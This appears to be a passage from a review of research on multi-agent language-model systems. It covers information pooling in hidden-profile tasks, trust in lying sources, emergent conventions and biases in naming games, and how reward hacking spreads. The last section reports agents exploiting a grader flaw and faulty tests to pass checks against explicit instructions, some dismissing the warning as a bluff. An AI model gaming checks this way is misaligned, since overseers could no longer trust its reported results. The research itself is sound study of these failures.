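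Stasser and Titus give two reasons why groups miss what one member knows. First, a fact is more likely to come up if more members know it. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. Second, people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, both tendencies favour the wrong option.

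A later experiment suggests that groups can use what one member knows once the others hear it. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that a single member knew.

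### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the method into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. The researchers wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of another 200 that GPT-4.1 wrote. To pass their check, a task had to be one that GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own share. The check therefore selected tasks that agents usually got wrong at first, whether or not discussion would correct them.

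In one of the handwritten tasks, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They all know that two towns have good shelter, one across a bridge and the other through a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the road up the hill. No single fact looks decisive, so an agent has no obvious reason to think that its own fact matters.

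Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Before discussion, each model scored between 8 and 22 per cent. After discussion, agents with divided information were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average. Discussion therefore reduced errors in most groups rather than amplifying them, but the groups still did far worse than single agents with all the facts, which were right 80.7 per cent of the time on average.

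The researchers also gave the three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned a dollar each for a correct answer.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54 per cent of the gap for people and 31 per cent for the agents, even though the agents did better than people at the tasks when they had all the facts. The comparison covered only three tasks and one older model, so it does not show that people are generally better at pooling information.

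Li and colleagues report that the problem gets worse in larger groups. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because they used different tasks for different group sizes, with only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six improved more than groups of five.

### Facts that nobody mentions

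A group can miss a fact because nobody mentions it or because the others give it too little weight. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them.

The starting figures in that test are suspiciously low. Across all 65 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right about 34 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 55 per cent. The researchers picked 15 of the 18 tasks at random, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The gain from disclosure may be smaller than it looks, but the final scores are close to those of a single agent with all the facts.

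The instructions may also discourage agents from sharing what they know. HiddenBench asks agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and does not tell them that their facts differ. On the three handwritten tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed raised accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent. Asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent, still well short of 73.3 per cent.

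Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, reached a similar conclusion by checking what the discussions contained. They ran HiddenBench with two small open models and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and found that agents stated at most 2.4 per cent of the private facts in full. Their method matched strings of text and would miss a paraphrase, so the agents probably shared more than this. But when a separate copy of each model was given the transcripts, it was right 22 to 34 per cent of the time, compared with 34 to 37 per cent, about chance, when given only the question and the options. The transcripts should have improved its accuracy if they had contained the decisive facts in any wording.

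Some agents keep back facts selectively. In the hiring task used by Mansuri and colleagues, each agent could reveal one private fact per round. Models that reason at length before answering tended to reveal facts that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. The researchers approximate a team's accuracy as

accuracy = (how often the team reveals enough evidence) × (how often it then answers correctly)

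A team that reveals enough evidence 30 per cent of the time and then uses it correctly 90 per cent of the time is right in 27 per cent of cases. A team that manages 60 per cent at both steps is right in 36 per cent. The reasoning models resembled the first team. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, resembled the second and gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

### Facts that others discount

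A group can still choose wrongly after its members have shared every fact. Imel and colleagues also wrote discussions in which agents stated every fact, then gave notes on them to a final decision-maker. In the hidden-profile arrangement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8 per cent of the time when each note listed the agents who had stated the fact, and 97.2 per cent of the time without those labels. With the labels, it gave extra weight to facts that four agents had stated, although all four had them only because the researchers had given them the same briefing.

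Removing the labels does not always help. When the misleading facts were the private ones, it lowered the accuracy of one of the small models by 10.6 points. The number of agents who report a fact is still useful evidence if they found it independently.

### Getting the facts out

A simple procedure helped a great deal on the same 18 HiddenBench tasks. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. Li and colleagues' three models scored between 73 and 80 per cent this way, although the agents were not told that their facts differed. The starting scores were the same as the suspiciously low ones already described, or similar, so the final scores are again more informative than the gains.

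Appointing agents to disagree gave mixed results. On the three handwritten tasks, one dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent. Gemini groups were already sharing information well on these tasks, and the dissenter apparently disrupted them.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, in which a controller decides before each message what the discussion needs and who should speak. It prompts the agent that has spoken least to offer new evidence, and the agent whose view differs most from the group's average to challenge the leading answer. Across 12 models, this beat fixed and unstructured discussion, and it sometimes beat agents that had all the facts from the start. The system's statistical guarantee covers how well each step scores on its own measure of progress,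 not whether the final answer is right.

These methods are easiest to apply when agents have little to share. A HiddenBench task has about eight facts in total. An agent that has worked on a project for weeks may have thousands of documents and messages. It cannot share them all, so it has to select what the others need without knowing what they already have.

### Stronger models

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a hidden-profile test of its own models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions about hiring, investment or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave a majority of their votes to the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

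With two options, a single coin toss would be right half the time, so most of these groups would have done better to toss a coin. (If a two-all tie counts as a failure, as Anthropic's description implies, four agents who each tossed a coin would succeed in 31 per cent of episodes. Even by that standard, the other models were close to guessing or worse.)

Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but its figures show one large jump. HiddenBench shows no dependable trend. Its tests found that versions of GPT-5 reasoned better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when given all the facts, but did not do substantially better in groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between the two conditions of any model, at 75 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67 per cent in groups and 98 per cent alone with all the facts. Imel and colleagues also found a large gap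 in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning switched off. It was right 90 per cent of the time when given every fact, but its groups were right 25 per cent of the time.

Greater capability can therefore narrow the gap a lot, as it did with Mythos 5, but it does not do so reliably and has not closed it. Mythos 5 groups still failed in about 15 per cent of episodes that a single informed agent would almost always have got right. Anthropic does not explain what these groups did differently, so it is unclear whether their agents mentioned more of their private facts or took one another's more seriously.

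### A liar among the sources

An agent that readily believes a lone colleague is also easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this risk with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts sent it reports that partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. The listener could still discover the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

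Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. One averaged every report, and the other ignored a scout's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts exposed it as the liar. As lying became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to about 0.62.

The two tests require opposite adjustments. A listener that trusts too easily does badly with a lying scout, while one that doubts every unconfirmed claim does badly in a hidden profile, where the decisive facts have only one source. Suppose a listener hears 100 reports that nobody else can confirm, half of them true, and the senders of 45 true reports and 10 false ones have good records.

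| The listener's rule | True reports rejected | False reports accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Accept half at random | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reject everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Accept only from senders with good records | 5 | 10 | 15 |

A group that becomes more sceptical of its members' reports accepts fewer false ones but rejects more true ones, and becoming less sceptical has the opposite effect. To make fewer mistakes overall, the group needs information that helps it tell true reports from false ones.

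*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in teams of four models that discussed problems for four rounds. The teams did worse than their most expert member, even when they knew who it was, because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. But this tendency also meant that accuracy hardly fell when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the work.

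A rule that favours rarely stated facts has the reverse problem. Imel and colleagues tested one by shortening a discussion to the facts that the fewest agents had stated. Decisions based on the shortened version were right 90 to 97 per cent of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared. Accuracy fell to between 18 and 40 per cent when the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones were private. Averaged over all arrangements, the rule was no better than keeping facts at random.

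### Conditional trust

Anthropic argues that trust should depend on the source and the circumstances, and that institutions make this possible among people. A court discounts testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome but protects a lone witness. A person who lies in a market risks their reputation. Agents don't have such institutions yet, and Anthropic suggests they need them.

Mythos 5's results give this idea some support. It did best on both tests, so it cannot simply be more trusting or more suspicious than the other models. However, Anthropic did not vary how sceptical any one model was, and did not test reputation or any other institution on these tasks, so its proposal still rests on analogy.

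Some of the conflict may come from treating two kinds of disagreement as the same. The lying scout contradicted others about things they had also observed. In the hiring example, agent 2's report on the work sample contradicts nobody, even if it supports a different candidate. An agent could doubt sources whose facts others have contradicted and still listen to one that reports something new. This would fail against a liar who lies only about things nobody else can check, in which case a record of past honesty would be useful.

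Such a record is harder to build for agents than for people. An operator can replace an agent that has a bad reputation with an identical copy that has none, so the record would probably have to follow the operator or the source of the data. Someone also has to find out which reports were true. A wrong report about a road soon becomes obvious, but a company that hires Cole may never learn how well Rivera would have done the job.

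Reputation also doesn't help a group learn a fact that nobody mentions, unless agents gain credit for volunteering information that others lack. Research on people offers a hint that familiarity might help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had clues the others lacked. The researchers found that strangers combined their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

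An organisation that runs all its own agents can read their files directly instead of waiting for them to share what they know. A program can copy each agent's sources into a shared record, which one agent then uses to make the decision. Reputation matters more when the agents have different owners, who may have good reasons to keep their files private and sometimes to lie about what is in them.

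## Populations that acquire a bias their members lack

A hidden profile has a right answer for the group to miss. Many things that groups settle have none, such as what to call a file or which of two equally good formats to use. A convention of this kind could as easily have turned out differently, so a group that keeps arriving at the same one has a bias. Researchers study how conventions form with the naming game. In the version they use with language models, it works as follows:

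1. A program draws two agents at random from a population.
2. Each agent picks a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent records both words and the result, and keeps only its last five encounters.

The program then draws another pair. No reward depends on the whole population agreeing, and the agents are not told that the population exists. Each agent gets a prompt that describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and lists the recent rounds. The agent then chooses a word for Player 1 to play, but "Player 2" is usually a different agent each time.

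Suppose four agents can each say M or Q. Each agent says the word that appears most often in its memory, counting its own words and its partners'. If the two words are tied, it repeats its last partner's word, and if its memory is empty, it picks at random.

| Who meets | What they say | What they will say next |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | M and M, by chance | Both M |
| Agents 3 and 4 | Q and M | Agent 3 M, agent 4 Q |
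| Agents 1 and 4 | M and Q | Both M |
| Any two agents | M and M | Both M |

Agents 1 and 2 both happened to say M in the first row. This put two Ms in agent 1's memory, so a single Q from agent 4 could not change its choice. Agent 4 had no such record and switched to M. Every later encounter is a match, and after five more encounters each, the agents remember only M. If agents 1 and 2 had both happened to say Q, the same pairings and one more encounter, between agents 2 and 3, would have led all four to choose Q.

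Longer memories make this possible. If the agents remembered only their last encounter, a pair that failed to match would swap words, and the number of agents using each word would never change. With longer memories, the outcome depends on how agents interpret a mixed record, and a language model can introduce a bias when it does so.

### Neutral agents, lopsided outcomes

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with copies of four models, usually in populations of 24. With ten letters to choose from, the populations settled on a single letter. A population round has as many encounters as there are agents, and the populations of three of the models settled within 15 rounds, or about 30 encounters per agent. With the whole alphabet to choose from, the populations always chose A, which single agents already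 strongly preferred.

The researchers also tested a choice between only Q and M. They asked agents with empty memories for thousands of first choices, and none of the four models showed a reliable preference. They then ran 40 populations of each model.

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
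| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The Llama results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The Claude result is weaker evidence, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. The effect also depends on the letters. Llama 3 populations that chose between F and J split 24 to 16, which could easily be chance.

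To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent does after each likely history. After one encounter, the agent repeats its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if it matched and drops it 97.3 per cent of the time if it did not. These rates are almost the same for each letter, and the overall share of M is still 48.7 per cent. After two encounters, the share of M rises to 56.3 per cent.

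The difference comes mainly from agents that have failed twice. An agent that said M and then Q goes back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that said Q and then M goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent indifferent between the letters would go back to its first letter equally often in both cases. Because of this asymmetry, agents hear M slightly more often, match on it more often, and so have more reason to say it again.

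The members therefore have the bias in how they respond to certain histories, though not in their first choice. The bias does not seem to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training had no initial preference between two random strings of characters, but by the second encounter it chose one of them 63 per cent of the time.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) offers the more mundane explanation that the agents may agree because their training data describes populations that agree. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a match, which is to repeat it.

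Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models assumed the game had only two players. Keeping the first word that works is sensible with one partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different words. Familiarity with such games may still explain part of the agreement, but it is a poor explanation for M beating Q in all 40 runs, because textbooks on coordination don't recommend one letter over another.

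### A bias amplified, created or reversed

Ariel Flint (also known as Ariel Flint Ashery), Aiello, Pastor-Satorras and Baronchelli published the final version of the follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, in August 2026. They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words from a test for stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young", and used four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen.

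Running a language model for every choice would be too slow for large populations, so the researchers took a shortcut. An encounter can go four ways, because each agent says one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore have

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories. For each one, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. A simulated agent then only has to look up its current memory and draw a word with those probabilities. This let them simulate populations of up to a million, according to Quadir, who wrote the announcement from City St George's, University of London.

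The shortcut seems sound. The preprint compares it with 1,000 live answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly for four memories, and about three such differences would be expected by chance. Populations of live agents also behaved much like simulated ones in three test cases, including the reversal described below.

The researchers compared an agent's first choice with the word on which its population settled, and found three kinds of gap.

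Some populations amplified their members' bias. Llama agents initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations of 24 settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean would suggest. Other populations developed a bias their members lacked. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but populations of 100 settled on "African" 98 per cent of the time. Some populations reversed their members' bias. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Smaller populations kept the original preference.

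The direction of the bias depends on the model as well as the words. With "her" and "his", agents of all four models made nearly identical first choices, but Qwen and Phi-4 populations then settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

Amplification is the least remarkable of these results. Suppose each agent prefers a word 60 per cent of the time. If 25 such agents voted independently, that word would win a majority 85 per cent of the time, and with 101 agents it would win 98 per cent of the time. Any method that turns many leanings into one decision exaggerates them in this way, so amplification alone does not show that the agents' encounters had any special effect. But independent votes cannot create or reverse a bias. Neutral voters would split evenly on average, however many there were, and a majority would never tend towards the word that most voters disfavour.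 Flint and colleagues note that simple agents with a fixed preference do not create or reverse a bias in the naming game either. Both results require agents whose preferences change with their memories.

The study's method contradicts Quadir's conclusion that no amount of testing on single agents will reveal such outcomes. The researchers questioned one copy of a model about 1,365 situations and calculated from its answers what a whole population would do. Testing first choices alone would have missed the bias, but testing later situations as well gave the researchers all the information they needed. This is harder in practice because an agent at work can be in far more than 1,365 situations.

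### Why the number of agents matters

Larger populations were more predictable for every model and every pair of words. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and all of them with 1,000.

Chance has less influence in a large group for the same reason that a large poll has a smaller margin of error. If ten neutral agents each make a first choice, about a third of the time they will split seven to three or more unevenly. A split like that can decide the matter within a few rounds, whichever way it goes. Among 10,000 neutral agents, the first choices will nearly always lie between 49 and 51 per cent. The lucky matches on one word cancel out the lucky matches on the other, and what remains is the slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories. (In an information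 cascade, by contrast, the first few agents decide the outcome however many follow.)

Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. The threshold is two agents for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall". For Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White", it is about 10,000, and luck still affects the outcome in smaller populations. A test with 20 agents could therefore show which word large populations settle on in the first case but give little idea of it in the second.

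*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts a convention as a norm only if repeated runs under the same conditions can end differently. A shared word can therefore be a norm in a small population. Above the threshold size, every run ends the same way, so the word is still a convention but no longer a norm.

### Two valleys

To explain the fixed outcomes, the researchers used a mean-field analysis, a method from physics that treats the population as infinite so that averages replace luck. Number the 1,365 memories, and let x_k be the share of agents that have memory k. Then

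rate of change of x_k = −x_k + Σ x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j), summed over all i and j

Here x_i × x_j is the chance that an encounter pairs an agent with memory i and one with memory j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the agent with memory i has memory k afterward. The sum therefore represents agents arriving at memory k, and −x_k represents those leaving it, because each encounter replaces an agent's old memory with a new one.

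The population stops changing when, for every possible memory, as many agents acquire it as lose it. This happens when all the agents remember only one word, or all remember only the other. Each of these two states may be stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance, or unstable, meaning that a small disturbance drives the population away from it. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends up in that state.

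For most combinations of model and words, either only the strong word's state is stable or both words' states are. When both are stable, a boundary separates the conditions that lead to each. Every population starts with empty memories, so an infinite one always ends in the same state, but a small one can cross the boundary by chance. Qwen's high threshold for "Black" and "White" probably means that the starting point is close to the boundary, where even small chance variations can change the outcome.

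In Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable, so large populations go on using both indefinitely.

The valleys are easier to see in a simpler experiment with only one quantity to follow. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told one agent at a time what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose A nearly always followed the formula

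P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h measures its own lean towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The group stops moving, on average, when

m = tanh(β × (m + h))

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group then chooses A 60 per cent of the time. The equation has three solutions. At 0.97 nearly everyone supports A, and at −0.93 nearly everyone supports B. The third, at −0.20, is the ridge. The group therefore moves to A unless B starts with more than about 60 per cent support. Above that level, the group moves to B even though its members lean towards A. If h is above 0.27, the valley on B's side disappears and the group ends up at A from any starting point.

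The experiments showed both patterns. Groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When 90 per cent of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" settled on renewable energy regardless of the starting split. More than 60 per cent of Gemma's opinion pairs had a second valley, compared with about 30 per cent for the version of ChatGPT in the study.

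### From words to decisions

In the title of Flint and colleagues' study, "misalignment" means a gap between an agent's first choice and its group's final choice, whereas in AI safety it usually means a conflict between what a system does and what people want. A population that settles on "gay" has not judged or mistreated anyone, because the word refers to nothing in the game. The researchers make no claim about which outcomes are desirable. The task has no correct answer, so these results cannot show that large groups make more mistakes.

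The setup is also narrow, which could affect the results. Every population consists of copies of one model and has only two words to choose from. The four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, had to answer before reasoning, although newer agents usually reason first. The prompt also misleadingly implied that each agent had a single partner. An agent that thinks it has one erratic partner may interpret a mixed record differently from one that knows it is meeting many strangers. In experiments with people, some players guessed that their partners were changing.

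Flint and colleagues also tested a richer version of the game, in which agents gave each other a short reason for each choice and remembered those reasons. Groups of neutral agents still developed a bias, and it still grew with the size of the group. The cost of running live conversations limited the test to a smaller range of group sizes, and the researchers say they need more tests to find out whether reversals also occur. So far, reversals have appeared only in the version where agents exchange single words.

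Some evidence comes from tasks where the quality of the result matters. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed which shares to buy, and groups of six identical agents judged which of two answers was better. The main variable was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, a modest initial bias became a consensus within one or two rounds. The investors concentrated on American shares, and judges running on GPT-3.5 favoured answers that GPT-3.5 had written. The investors also earned lower returns, and the judges agreed less with human judges. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted their initial biases better.

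These cases show amplification, so they do not confirm that groups create or reverse biases in practical work, but they do show that a shared preference can make decisions worse. Flint and colleagues saw the same effects at different temperatures, so adding randomness is not a dependable remedy.

Okawa also found that groups of differing agents were less prone to biased consensus than groups of identical ones. Whether this holds for the naming game is unknown, because Flint and colleagues left populations of mixed models to future work. Results from related games suggest that mixing models has drawbacks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of the same model, which helped when the aim was to choose differently and hurt when it was to choose alike. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*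 (2026) found that mixing models made a group's behaviour more varied but did not improve its performance. A mixed population might avoid a biased convention partly because it has more difficulty forming any convention.

### Networks and stubborn minorities

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other, but most working systems restrict who communicates with whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one network, every agent had four fixed neighbours. In another, a few hubs had many connections and most agents had few.

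Of the 44 combinations of model and words, 42 reached agreement on every network. In 40 of these, the same word usually won on every network, so the bias is not just a product of random mixing. The other two of the 42 both involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. Larger populations made both outcomes more certain, so the network had changed which word was strong.

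Fixed neighbours also allowed Llama populations to agree on "young" or "old", which they never did when they mixed freely. When the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours, the agreement disappeared. Lasting local ties therefore seem to help, perhaps because small clusters can agree first. (These were all simulated agents. The naming game with live models on a network has so far involved groups of only 16, as in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026).)

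An established convention can change if some agents refuse to follow it. Ashery and colleagues started with populations in which every agent used the same letter, then made some of the agents say the other letter every time. The table gives the smallest number of these agents that got the rest to switch.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
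| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The letter that populations tended to adopt was also harder to dislodge, except with Claude, which had shown little sign of a preference. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any pressure. In experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent of the group. For the models it ranged from 2 per cent to a majority of 67 per cent, but each figure comes from only three to ten runs.

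The position of the stubborn agents can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues found that, on the network with the most pronounced hubs, stubborn agents had to make up 35 per cent of the population to overturn a typical convention if they had the fewest connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and only 3 per cent if they were at the hubs.

Limiting contact does not reliably protect a population either. For Phi-4, the share of randomly placed opponents needed to overturn the strong word fell from 29 per cent with free mixing to 13 per cent when each agent had only four neighbours, but for Llama it rose from 24 to 31 per cent. To find out how easily a few agents could change a group's habits, an operator would have to test the model and network actually in use, starting with the best-connected agents.

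## Cheating that spreads through accepted work

Agents can also learn from one another to do things their instructions forbid. The best-studied example is reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check without doing the work the check is meant to measure.

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates. As Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, they gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures ranging from simple problems to open ones. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a grading program decided which proofs to accept. The researchers told every agent not to cheat and warned that they would detect any attempt and give it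 no credit.

The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system copied it to the library for all the agents to study. It also closed the problem to the other agents, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

The group solved 37 of the problems in just under an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that made it accept false proofs. Within half an hour, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

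The cheating spread mostly through the library. Agents that searched it for useful methods found false proofs among the real ones, worked out how these had passed, and saved the method in their own notes, so it could spread without any agent recommending it. Shared files had also kept a false belief going in the AI Village, but the false proofs in this library had the grader's approval, which the empty mailing list never had.

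Nine of the 100 agents ignored the rule and used the flaw, and another five refused at first but then joined in. Twenty-four objected, and 62 never noticed because they were still working on hard proofs when the problems ran out. The cheating spread from one agent to only 14, but those 14 produced 48 per cent of the group's accepted results.

One agent that turned to cheating had seen others cheat without consequence and concluded that the researchers' warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others pointed out that honest work was a waste of effort if a cheater could claim the problem first. They were right, because each problem closed after one accepted proof.

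### Why the objectors failed

The objectors outnumbered the cheaters. One objector, prover-beta, checked the library, told three peers that the group had been swindled, and stopped work in protest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it, so every false proof stayed there as accepted work and its problem stayed closed. A false proof took a fraction of the effort of a real one, so agents could submit it faster. According to prover-rho's post on the public board, no problems were left by the time it posted.

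Paglieri and colleagues conclude that such groups need graduated penalties and a way to resolve disputes. The Next Web adds that the channels that spread the cheating also let other agents detect it, and that cutting off communication would not have prevented it. The first claim is sound, but the second is doubtful because only one agent in 100 seems to have found the flaw in the first hour. Without the library, most of the other 13 cheaters would probably have worked honestly for longer. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but neither account mentions a run without the library, which would settle the question.

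### Planting the cheat on purpose

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) supplies many of the missing comparisons. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments collected 20,111 submissions from six commercial models, and most of the submissions came from GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the problem, while cheating agents made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. The system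 labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and everything else as rejected.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents in teams of four or 16 cheated. In later rounds, 94 per cent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

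That comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents were not randomly assigned to see one. They saw one if a teammate had already cheated, which was more likely on problems that tempted every agent. A later experiment removed this difficulty by planting zero, one, two or three accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect for Luna is therefore about 52 percentage points rather than 90.

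Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat at all. In all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see unlabelled copies of six neighbours' latest code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

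The planted cheater can't have caused all of this cheating. It had only six neighbours among the 191 agents free to choose, yet about 21 agents per network cheated in that first round. Some of them were probably reacting to failure. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Evidently, agents can start cheating because the system keeps rejecting honest work, and the cheating then spreads when their work is accepted.

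### Permission, norm or technique

An agent that sees an accepted cheat might learn the technique, or it might infer that the system permits cheating or that cheating is normal among its peers. The difference matters because changing a label does not make agents unlearn a technique they have already seen.

Four of Vaid's results for GPT-5.6 Luna, taken from three experiments, can be set side by side.

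| | Empty record | Record shows a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Instructions explain acceptance, and any cheat has the label "accepted" | 44% | 96% |

The 44 per cent is the clearest evidence for permission. Those agents worked alone, with no cheat to copy and no teammates to imitate. The only addition was a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. (An agent could also take that sentence as plain information about what earns credit, which is not quite the same as permission.)

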